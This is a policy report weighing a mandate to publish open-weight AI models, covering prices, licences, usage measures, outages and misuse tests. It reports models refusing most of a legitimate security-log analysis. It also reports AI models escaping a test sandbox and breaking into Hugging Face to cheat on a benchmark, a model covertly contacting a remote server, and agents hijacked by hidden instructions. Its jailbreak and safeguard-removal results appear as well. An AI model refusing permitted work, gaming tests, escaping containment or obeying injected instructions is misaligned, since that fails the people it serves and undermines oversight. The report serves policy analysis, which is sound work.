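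How much customers save by using an open model depends on which closed model they would otherwise use. In August, GLM-5.3 scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' index of economically useful tasks, at $0.68 a task, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34 a task, 3.4 times as much. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 61 at about $1 a task. Cheap open models may have forced OpenAI to keep its prices down, or its model may have been cheaper to run. Artificial Analysis has since revised the index, so current scores are lower.

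### Licences and the number of hosts

Hosts can compete to serve a model only if its licence allows it. The Manhattan Institute reports that, among models with more than 20 billion weights, 81 per cent of Chinese releases carried the permissive Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 per cent of American ones. The leading Chinese developers have since moved towards more restrictive licences, according to Interconnects. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and MiniMax's M3 both require commercial agreements from some hosts, and Z.ai dropped the MIT licence for GLM-5.3. Google and Meta adopted Apache 2.0, though Meta did not give everyone equally free terms for its larger Muse Spark Open, published in October.

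Under GLM-5.3's licence, a company that sells access to models must pass a security review by Z.ai if its group's revenue exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. Only the biggest cloud companies reach that threshold, and for everyone else the licence works much like MIT, as noze's *GLM-5.3* points out. Moonshot's threshold for K3 is far lower, at $20 million.

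K3 had only seven hosts when Artificial Analysis compared them, and the three cheapest, including Moonshot, all charged $2.31. The separate agreements Moonshot requires may have discouraged hosts or kept prices level. K3 also has nearly four times as many weights as GLM-5.3, so fewer companies have the machines to run it. Two models are too few to separate the effects of licence and size.

Developers have a good reason to tighten their licences. If 23 other companies sell GLM-5.3, some at less than half of Z.ai's price, most of the income from the model goes to companies that paid nothing to train it. Low prices therefore make it harder for a developer to pay for its next model. It can make up the shortfall with income from a more profitable business, as Meta does with advertising, or with subsidies, which the Manhattan Institute believes Chinese developers receive.

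### Downloads, tokens and money

The most commonly cited figures on open models come from Hugging Face. From February 2025 to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads there and American models for 36.5 per cent, according to the company's spring 2026 report, which the Manhattan Institute cites. Developers had posted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, put Qwen's downloads at more than 700 million by January 2026. They work for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a stake in open models through the start-ups it invests in.

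OpenRouter and a16z found that Chinese open-weight models' share of tokens on the OpenRouter gateway rose from 1.2 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in the busiest weeks of 2025. Ramaswamy and Perault describe the second figure as a share of "all AI usage", which overstates it because most people use AI through apps such as ChatGPT, whose traffic doesn't pass through OpenRouter. By April 2026, Chinese laboratories had more than 45 per cent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens. That figure may include closed models, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

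Vercel, a company that hosts websites, runs a similar gateway. The Global Times, citing the Xinhua news agency, reported that open-weight models took 54 per cent of the gateway's tokens on 25 August 2026 and a record 62 per cent on 22 August. The record fell on a Saturday, when offices were quiet, and four days after the release of GLM-5.3, which developers were probably trying out. Vercel's figures show that open models are popular with people who build web software, but two days in August are weak evidence about the rest of the year.

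The measures rank suppliers differently because each counts a different event. Suppose a hospital downloads a Qwen model once and uses it to process a billion tokens a month on its own server. That adds one to Hugging Face's count and nothing to OpenRouter's, and Alibaba earns nothing. A student who downloads ten models just to try them adds ten to Hugging Face's count. Someone who pays $20 a month for ChatGPT appears in neither count but brings in more money than the hospital and the student.

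| Measure | What it counts | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Each time a person or program fetches a model | Users of closed models, and anyone who gets the weights elsewhere or rents access |
| Derivative models | Altered versions that people post publicly | Companies that fine-tune models in private |
| OpenRouter tokens | Text that passes through one gateway | App users, companies that buy directly from a developer, and those who run models themselves |
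| Vercel tokens | Text that passes through another gateway, mostly from web developers | The same groups |
| Revenue | What customers pay | Anyone who runs a free model on their own machines |

Token counts also overstate the use of wordy models. GLM-5.3 generated 135 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis' tests, while the median for open models of similar size was 104 million, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3*. It would therefore get a larger share of a gateway's token traffic than a more concise model that did the same work.

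Revenue would probably favour American companies much more. If a gateway sent 54 per cent of its tokens to open models, and closed models cost five times as much per token, open models would receive only 19 per cent of the money. Governments can use revenue to judge which suppliers can afford to train the next frontier model. Downloads and derivatives are more useful for the geostrategic argument in the Action Plan, because they show which models engineers are learning and building tools for. Even these measures blur nationality, because some of the largest American open releases of 2026 were built on Chinese models, according to the Manhattan Institute.

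A good survey asking companies which models they run, where and why would fill many of these gaps. Ramaswamy and Perault state that 80 per cent of developers who build with open-source tools use Chinese ones, but don't explain how the developers were counted. They also cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 78 per cent of business users said open source improves security, but they do so when discussing open-source software in general.

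They also cite research estimating that switching from closed models to open ones in 2025 would have cut average prices by more than 70 per cent and saved users $25 billion. Some users who stayed with closed models probably did waste money out of habit or ignorance, but others presumably paid for better answers, support or legal protection. Because the estimate is based on prices alone, the $25 billion is better read as an upper limit on the waste.

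### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case for the resilience of open models is the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, which began with a test at OpenAI. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype it didn't intend to release. OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters it uses for customers to measure their full ability.

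The test machines had no direct connection to the internet, but the models could install software through an intermediary program called Artifactory. They found a previously unknown flaw in it, then moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. On 9 July they began attacking Hugging Face as a possible source of the benchmark's answers.

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets that people upload. The models used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in that process and run their own code. From there they collected passwords and keys, spread to several groups of servers over a weekend, and took test answers from the company's live database. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they stopped on 13 July after about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. An employee who worked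 on Hugging Face's technical report told Forlini that the models ran every destructive cloud command they tried in a mode that only simulates the result.

Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. To find out what had happened, its staff wanted AI agents to read the whole log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first used leading commercial models, but the log was full of real attack commands. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

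The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. By their own estimate, they finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, and they did it without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose models were responsible. OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. OpenAI says its security team found the unusual activity itself, but Forlini relays a Reuters report that OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face only after Hugging Face's announcement.

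Hugging Face concluded that companies should have a capable model tested and ready to run on their own machines before an attack, but that the incident was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This is sensible advice, though it comes from a company that exists to distribute open models and that had the chips and engineers to run a large one at short notice. A reader asked under the announcement whether a small firm could manage with a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, but nobody has tested that on this log.

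Openness may not have been the only solution. After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives vetted security teams wider use of its models. If Hugging Face had already been in such a programme, the refusals might not have happened, but it would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company.

The incident is weak evidence for a mandate. Hugging Face got what it needed from GLM-5.2, a model well short of the frontier that Z.ai had published voluntarily a month earlier. To support compulsory release of frontier models, a case would have to involve a defender that failed with the best open model but would have succeeded with a closed one it couldn't use in time.

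The attack also exposed the open ecosystem's reliance on Hugging Face, where many users get their models. If the intruders had altered those models, users around the world might have installed them. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets, but an openness mandate would send more traffic through the site unless developers posted their weights in several places.

### Staying in service when a provider fails

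Having several hosts for the same model protects customers against ordinary breakdowns. If two hosts each work 99 per cent of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down together for about one minute a week, compared with about 100 minutes for either alone. OpenRouter automatically sends a request to another host when the first returns an error. In late November most listings for GLM-5.3 were available more than 99 per cent of the time, but one was available only 95 per cent of the time, and its customers would have gained most from the switch. But failures are often related. For example, two hosts that rent servers in the same data centre will lose power at the same moment.

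A closed model hosted on several clouds offers some of the same protection, but none when the developer withdraws the model everywhere at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after the Commerce Department's letter. Customers with the weights on their own servers could have kept using it.

Governments can also lose access to models. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, and Anthropic went to court the following month. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) argues that open weights suit a government in this position, because no company can take away a model the government already holds, whatever the company's usage policy or finances. Grogan gives no data on how often governments have lost access.

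Public weights do provide this protection, but a government could also get it by paying a developer for a private copy of a closed model to keep on its own machines, under a contract that lets it continue using the model if the company refuses to cooperate or goes bankrupt. That would cost more than a free download and would be available only to customers with the money and bargaining power to demand it, which few hospitals have.

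### Whether the market needs a mandate

Scholars who worry about concentration see AI as a possible natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Training a frontier model is expensive, while answering one more question costs very little. If two firms each spend $500 million on equally good models, competition pushes their prices down towards running costs and neither recovers its investment. Investors who expect this may refuse to fund the second firm. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman add that more users bring more data, which improves the leading model and attracts still more users. They want regulators to act before one company becomes too powerful to regulate.

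Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, disagree. They accept that only three companies, or perhaps three and a half, reliably build the very best models, but argue that matching one of those models about six months later is cheap, because training methods keep improving and each extra gain in ability takes disproportionately more computing power. Their example is DeepSeek V3, which caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They also think user data matters less than it did, since developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers, and success depends on how many good training environments a company's engineers can build.

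Their third argument is that some market power is useful. A firm that can charge high prices for a few months has a reason to invest, as patent law assumes, and rules that took away those profits could lead to worse models and higher prices later. They therefore recommend that governments do nothing for now. They are arguing against price controls and publicly owned AI, but their reasoning applies more strongly to an openness mandate, which would end a developer's head start on launch day.

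Much of the essay's evidence, however, consists of models that companies chose to publish, and its main examples of fast followers are Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Its case against a mandate is therefore good while those companies keep publishing, but weaker if they stop. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and partly reversed that decision in October, which shows how quickly a company's decisions about publishing can change. A fast follower that sold only closed models would still compete with the leader, but it wouldn't create competition among hosts.

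Goldstein and Salib leave out chips and cloud computing, which they prefer to analyse separately, but these are the main bottleneck for open models. At least one of GLM-5.3's 24 hosts, SambaNova, designs its own processors, but most have to buy or rent them, and the two chips that SemiAnalysis compares for GLM-5.2 both come from Nvidia. Even when hosts' prices fall to the cost of computing, that cost includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia raised its prices by a fifth, every host that depends on its chips would eventually have to charge more, however hard the hosts competed. Google's own chips offer some competition, as Goldstein and Salib point out, but a mandate to publish weights would not increase it.

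Most of the strongest open models come from China, which is a further problem for the resilience argument. A company that replaces a closed American model with Qwen depends on Alibaba instead of an American provider for the next version, and it may inherit security flaws that are hard to find. Its existing copy would keep working if Alibaba stopped releasing new versions, so the company would have time to switch, provided a comparable model is available. The shortage of American alternatives is the strongest competitive reason for some kind of government help, though it could justify subsidies as easily as a mandate.

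### Separating policy from the market

None of these figures isolates the effect of US policy. Hugging Face's comparison gives a single total for the year to February 2026, so it mixes about five months before the Action Plan with seven months after it. OpenRouter's figures cover a longer period, but Chinese models were already gaining share there before the plan, after DeepSeek released R1 and while Chinese companies were publishing under permissive licences. Their share kept rising after the plan, which was meant to help American models. The plan may have had little effect, or American models might have done even worse without it.

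Researchers could learn more from two events. Anthropic's models became unavailable on 12 June 2026 for reasons unrelated to price, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Daily token counts for those weeks would show how many customers moved to open models, how many chose another closed model and how many returned. Vercel's two August figures are too late and too few for this, but the gateways have the records. The second event is Z.ai's change of licence. Researchers could compare how quickly hosts adopted GLM-5.2, under the MIT licence, and GLM-5.3, under the new terms, and see whether the biggest clouds avoided GLM-5.3.

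Both comparisons cover only how customers and hosts react to existing models and would miss a mandate's effect on which models companies decide to train. No country has imposed such a mandate on frontier models, so estimates of that effect still depend on assumptions about how investors would respond.

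## Tests and records of misuse

The low prices and choice of hosts that let a start-up build on GLM-5.3 are just as useful to a criminal. Opponents of mandatory release argue that published weights are also harder to police than a closed service, because users can alter them, run them without monitoring and keep them indefinitely. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept most of this argument. Their agreement is more credible because several of them work for Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3.

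Tse and colleagues write that only one user has to remove an open model's safeguards, because that person can share the altered copy with everyone else. Labels that mark text or images as AI-made are also easy to lose. They add that running and altering the largest models takes expensive machines and skilled people, so they expect the risk from those models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. Altering a large model does take those resources, but anyone can rent an unaltered GLM-5.3 by the token.

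In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The absence of such misuse is some evidence of safety, but only for the models of that time, which were much weaker than those of late 2026. Tests can reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it, so much of the debate depends on them.

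### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Developers used to judge the danger of an open release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests, but that count is a poor measure when people can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but could not train one like gpt-oss from scratch.

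The researchers acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's training tools on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They first reduced its refusals to nearly zero, with little effect on its general ability. They then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking. They compared these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse.

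Under OpenAI's risk policy, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that level. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory know-how and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

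Wallace and colleagues trained the hacking version on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its gain on harder, professional ones was within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. Most of the failures had nothing to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many tries against a private copy of a program, but would probably set off alarms on a live system.

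OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered. Another open model was already at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests, but gpt-oss clearly beat the others on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting.

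OpenAI was judging its own product and wanted to release it, but one flaw in the comparison worked against that interest. The researchers did not give the competing open models the same extra training, so they underestimated what an attacker could already do with those models and made gpt-oss look relatively more dangerous. But the training sets were small and the tools simple, so a better-prepared attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. The biology tests asked about laboratory work, and a good score doesn't mean a novice could do it.

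No developer has set a better example of how to test an open model before release than OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### Hacking ability in Chinese open models

The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, began publishing tests of Chinese models in September 2025, starting with a comparison of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to CAISI, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Two months later, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek.

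By the summer of 2026 the Chinese models were much stronger. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports results on ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Its score is how many of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running its own code on the target. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when Z.ai released it, though closed American models scored up to nearly three times as high. CAISI tested those closed models with their outer filters switched off, to measure ability.

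Kimi K3 came out the following month. Four days before Moonshot published the weights, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent about two weeks earlier, so differences of two or three points on such tests don't mean much. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so for about half of the flaws.

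The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need around 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of the attack. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the most reliable closed models did so in six or seven. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. The result therefore suggests that K3 could take over a small, badly defended network once someone had given it access, but it is little evidence of how K3 would do against a well-defended one.

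In August Z.ai warned that its next model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In Anthropic's study *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic had first announced this ability in its own Mythos Preview five months earlier.

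Two companies published further comparisons. The security firm Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through simulated multi-stage attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The Israeli firm A Security planted 14 flaws in each of several purpose-built web applications and had models search for them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

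| Open model | Task | Result | Closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on Chrome's V8 | 21.4% | 38.1% (Claude Opus 4.8) to 57.2% (Mythos Preview) | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 of 32 on average | Step 28.5 on average for the best US models | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Working attacks on software flaws, tested by Anthropic | 12% of attempts | 14% (Mythos) | The Straits Times |
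| GLM-5.3 | Attacks with many stages, tested by Irregular | 3 of 13 scenarios at least once | 9 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra, in a similar but not identical test) | The Straits Times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Planted flaws in web applications, tested by A Security | 93% found | 86% (Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best closed model tested) | Infosecurity Magazine |

GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview in one comparison but was far behind GPT-6 Astra in the other, partly because GPT-6 Astra is newer. Open models also seem weaker at long operations than at single tasks. UK AISI had found the same with GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks.

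The Chinese models scored higher in A Security's test, but each application had 14 flaws, so the gap between 93 and 86 per cent is one flaw. The test also ran the models inside A Security's own software and included none from Anthropic. The difference in cost was larger. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, while the closed models cost between $9.54 and $31.85. These figures leave out some of the costs of a full scan, but an attacker who wants to try thousands of targets will care more about a tenfold saving than about one extra flaw.

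GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious requests but never refused during ten longer tasks that involved building an attack. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants mandatory tests for open models, so it had reason to publicise this result, but Irregular also saw no refusals. Z.ai's two weeks of safety work evidently did not produce reliable safeguards.

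CAISI described its figures as a lower bound, because people who have the weights can remove the model's refusals. The figures are more informative about people who rent the model from a host and cannot alter it.

### Faults that harm a model's own users

Some of the tests that politicians cite against Chinese models concern a different danger, harm to the person or company using the model. In 2025 CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Attackers do this by hiding instructions in material the agent will read, such as a message or calendar entry. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as those built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

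Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but they supported this only for DeepSeek's models of that year. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in 2026, none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked, though the model withstood fewer rounds of tailored attacks than the closed American models. Since both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models are open, DeepSeek's weakness probably came from its training rather than from the release of its weights.

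A harder problem is a model that treats users differently. In November 2025 the security firm CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek's R1. It ran the model from the downloaded weights so that filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the answers. The researchers gave R1 the same programming tasks many times and changed only incidental details, such as where the customer was based. With no such details, about 19 per cent of the programs had serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27 per cent. For users connected with Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, R1 refused in about 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer.

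CrowdStrike did not claim that DeepSeek had deliberately made R1 write worse code when prompts contained certain words. Training the model to follow the Communist Party's line might have taught it to associate those words with bad outcomes, and worse code could be a side effect. The effect was smaller than headlines suggested. Mentioning Tibet raised the number of flawed programs from 19 to about 27 in every hundred. A company that tested R1 only on ordinary prompts would not have found the difference. CrowdStrike's test covered only one developer's model, so it can't show whether other Chinese models behave similarly.

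Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports a more recent case, in which researchers at Cohere Labs found that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running offline, occasionally tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server in Beijing. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 tasks. Other security firms reproduced the behaviour and thought it was more likely an accident of training than a deliberate back door, though they could not rule out a back door. A tester would have to run about 300,000 tasks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000, and ExploitBench has only 41. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was therefore right to warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some differences in how Chinese models behave.

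These faults are reasons to check a model before using it, and perhaps to prefer a supplier from a friendly country, but not to keep American models closed. An openness mandate that gave companies a good American alternative to Qwen would reduce this kind of risk.

### Making a model safer before release

Developers can't watch or correct a published model, so they have to build any lasting protection into its weights. One approach is to train the model so that its refusals are hard to undo. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined published defences of this kind and found that small changes in the attacker's set-up could defeat them. They warned that it was easy to mistake such defences for durable ones.

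Filtering the training data works differently, because a model can't be made to reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had removed material relevant to biological weapons. The models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects and resisted long attempts to teach them the missing material. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. These models were also small, and nobody knows how far the result applies to a model of K3's size, which can work out more of the missing material by reasoning.

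OpenAI tried a weaker form of data filtering on gpt-oss, roughly halving the share of several biological datasets in the training text. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained with all of that material, and found no substantial difference in biology. The two models differed in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all of the relevant material, since a model can learn a fact from the half that remains.

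Filtering training data may also do little to limit a model's hacking ability. Colville reports that Moonshot took great care to remove dangerous hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published on 5 November 2026. Moonshot estimated that this lowered the model's hacking score by 9.5 percentage points. Yet the model scored 81 on the company's own benchmark, up from 33 for its predecessor. If Moonshot's estimate refers to the same benchmark, the model would have gained about 57 points without the filter instead of 48, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement.

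Moonshot attributed the model's improved hacking to better general programming data. This makes sense, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. Weapons biology depends more on specific facts, which a developer can leave out of the training data. Filtering that data is therefore a promising safeguard against biological misuse, but it can only slow gains in hacking ability. To make an open model bad at hacking, a developer would have to make it bad at programming, and few customers would want such a model.

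Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models set lower warning thresholds than developers of closed ones, because they can't monitor or filter how people use a dangerous ability after release. At a conference in November, a DeepSeek researcher said the company was considering restricting some of its models' abilities, according to Colville. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro even though it was the strongest open model at hacking on Artificial Analysis' tests and refused nothing on safety grounds. The company argued that defenders should have such tools and that these tools shouldn't be concentrated in a few proprietary systems.

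### Cyberattacks on record

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

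Resold access to closed services reduces the marginal risk of open models, because an attacker who can buy a stolen account has less need for an open model. The company that runs the service can close the account once it notices, but nobody can take away a downloaded model. Open models therefore probably make attacks cheaper and harder to interrupt, more than they make new kinds of attack possible.

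The most serious case linked to an open model occurred in South Korea, where someone broke into several of the country's largest banks and other financial firms within a few days in late September and early October 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing public reports, writes that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model, and calls the case an early warning. How much the publication of the weights contributed depends on how the attacker ran the model. Publication made no difference if the attacker used DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have cut off access, but nobody could have cut off access to a private copy.

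Attackers have misused closed models just as seriously. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The attackers got round the safeguards by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic noticed the activity because it could see the traffic, then banned the accounts and warned the victims. The case shows that safeguards on a closed model can fail and that monitoring can limit the damage.

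Closed models sometimes cause harm without any attacker. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to cheat on a test, and no published weights were involved. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed various security incidents involving their agents, though no comprehensive federal rule requires them to. Chinese companies' technical papers describe agents that misused network access they already had or crashed internal systems, but none describes an agent that escaped a properly secured test environment or harmed an outside party. China requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public, so the lack of published reports is weak evidence that no such incidents have occurred.

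The public record isn't enough to determine whether open or closed models cause more harm, because a closed model's developer can find misuse in its own logs and report it, while misuse of a private copy of an open model becomes known only if the victim notices and investigators identify the model. Identifying the model can be difficult, as it was at Hugging Face.

The evidence that open models are capable of cyberattacks is strong, since several governments and companies have measured it. The evidence that attackers use them is fairly good, but the evidence on how many attacks would not have happened without them is weak, because estimating that number would require knowing what each attacker would have done instead. A mandate would add to the risk only where the closed models it forced into the open were better than the best voluntary releases. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scores only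 three points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important benchmark, but closed models may still have a large lead in long operations against whole networks.

### Biology

Nobody is publicly known to have carried out a biological attack with the help of an open model, so all the evidence comes from tests. NTIA's reassuring 2024 finding and OpenAI's 2025 result for gpt-oss are now out of date.

OpenAI had already treated one closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. If ability in biology has risen along with general ability, the best open models of 2026 have probably passed the High threshold, which gpt-oss stayed below. This is an inference from overall scores, and a model can be unusually weak in one subject, especially if its developer filtered the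 training data.

CAISI tested how GLM-5.2 responded to sensitive biological questions. It answered more often, and in more detail, than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But the benchmark measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer would have counted against the model as much as a dangerous one. CAISI also did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the safeguards removed.

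A government could fill this gap without the developer's permission. It could download the weights of GLM-5.3 or K3.1 Pro, repeat OpenAI's worst-case test in a secure laboratory, and compare the results with those of closed models and of novices using a search engine. The best design would have volunteers attempt harmless stand-ins for the difficult laboratory steps, some with the model and some without, because text has helped least with laboratory work. Until someone publishes such a study on a current open model, there is little evidence for or against marginal risk in biology.

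The possible harm from biological misuse is so large that a small increase in its probability could outweigh considerable benefits, and published weights cannot be recalled. A mandate would also change current practice more in biology than in most fields, because companies treat their best models as dangerous there and rely on filters and monitoring to prevent misuse. Publishing the weights at launch would remove both protections, regardless of what Chinese developers had already released.

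### Abusive sexual imagery

Harm from open models is best documented in abusive sexual imagery, the one field where NTIA found strong evidence in 2024. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove child abuse images online, reported in October 2023 that users had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts judged that nearly 3,000 of them broke British law. The foundation counted 3,440 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024.

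The history of Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows why recalling an open model fails. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand confirmed abuse images in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to pictures from which developers had drawn the model's training data. Stability AI had already removed explicit pictures from the training data of the next version, but that did not change existing copies of version 1.5, and many users disliked the new version and kept the old one. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted the main copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face, but other people soon reposted it.

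Closed services have caused the same kind of harm on a large scale when their owners did not use the controls they had. In January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to alter photographs of real women and children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X restricted the feature within weeks under pressure from several governments. Nobody could restrict Stable Diffusion 1.5 in this way, because people can run copies of it on their own computers.

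The evidence that open models added to this harm is therefore strong, but it has limited bearing on an openness mandate. Anyone who wants to make abusive still images already has the tools, so publishing another image model would add little. Publishing a frontier video model would add more, because the best video services are closed and have filters, and a published model could make far more convincing videos of real people. A mandate for frontier models written with chatbots in mind might cover video generators by accident, so legislators would have to decide explicitly whether to exempt them.

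## How far open models trail the frontier, and what holding one back achieves

Publishing a frontier model adds to misuse only until someone else would have published an equally capable one, and most of the benefit to competition ends then too. The arguments for and against a mandate therefore both depend on the capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Estimates made in 2026 range from about two to ten months.

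### Measurements of the lag

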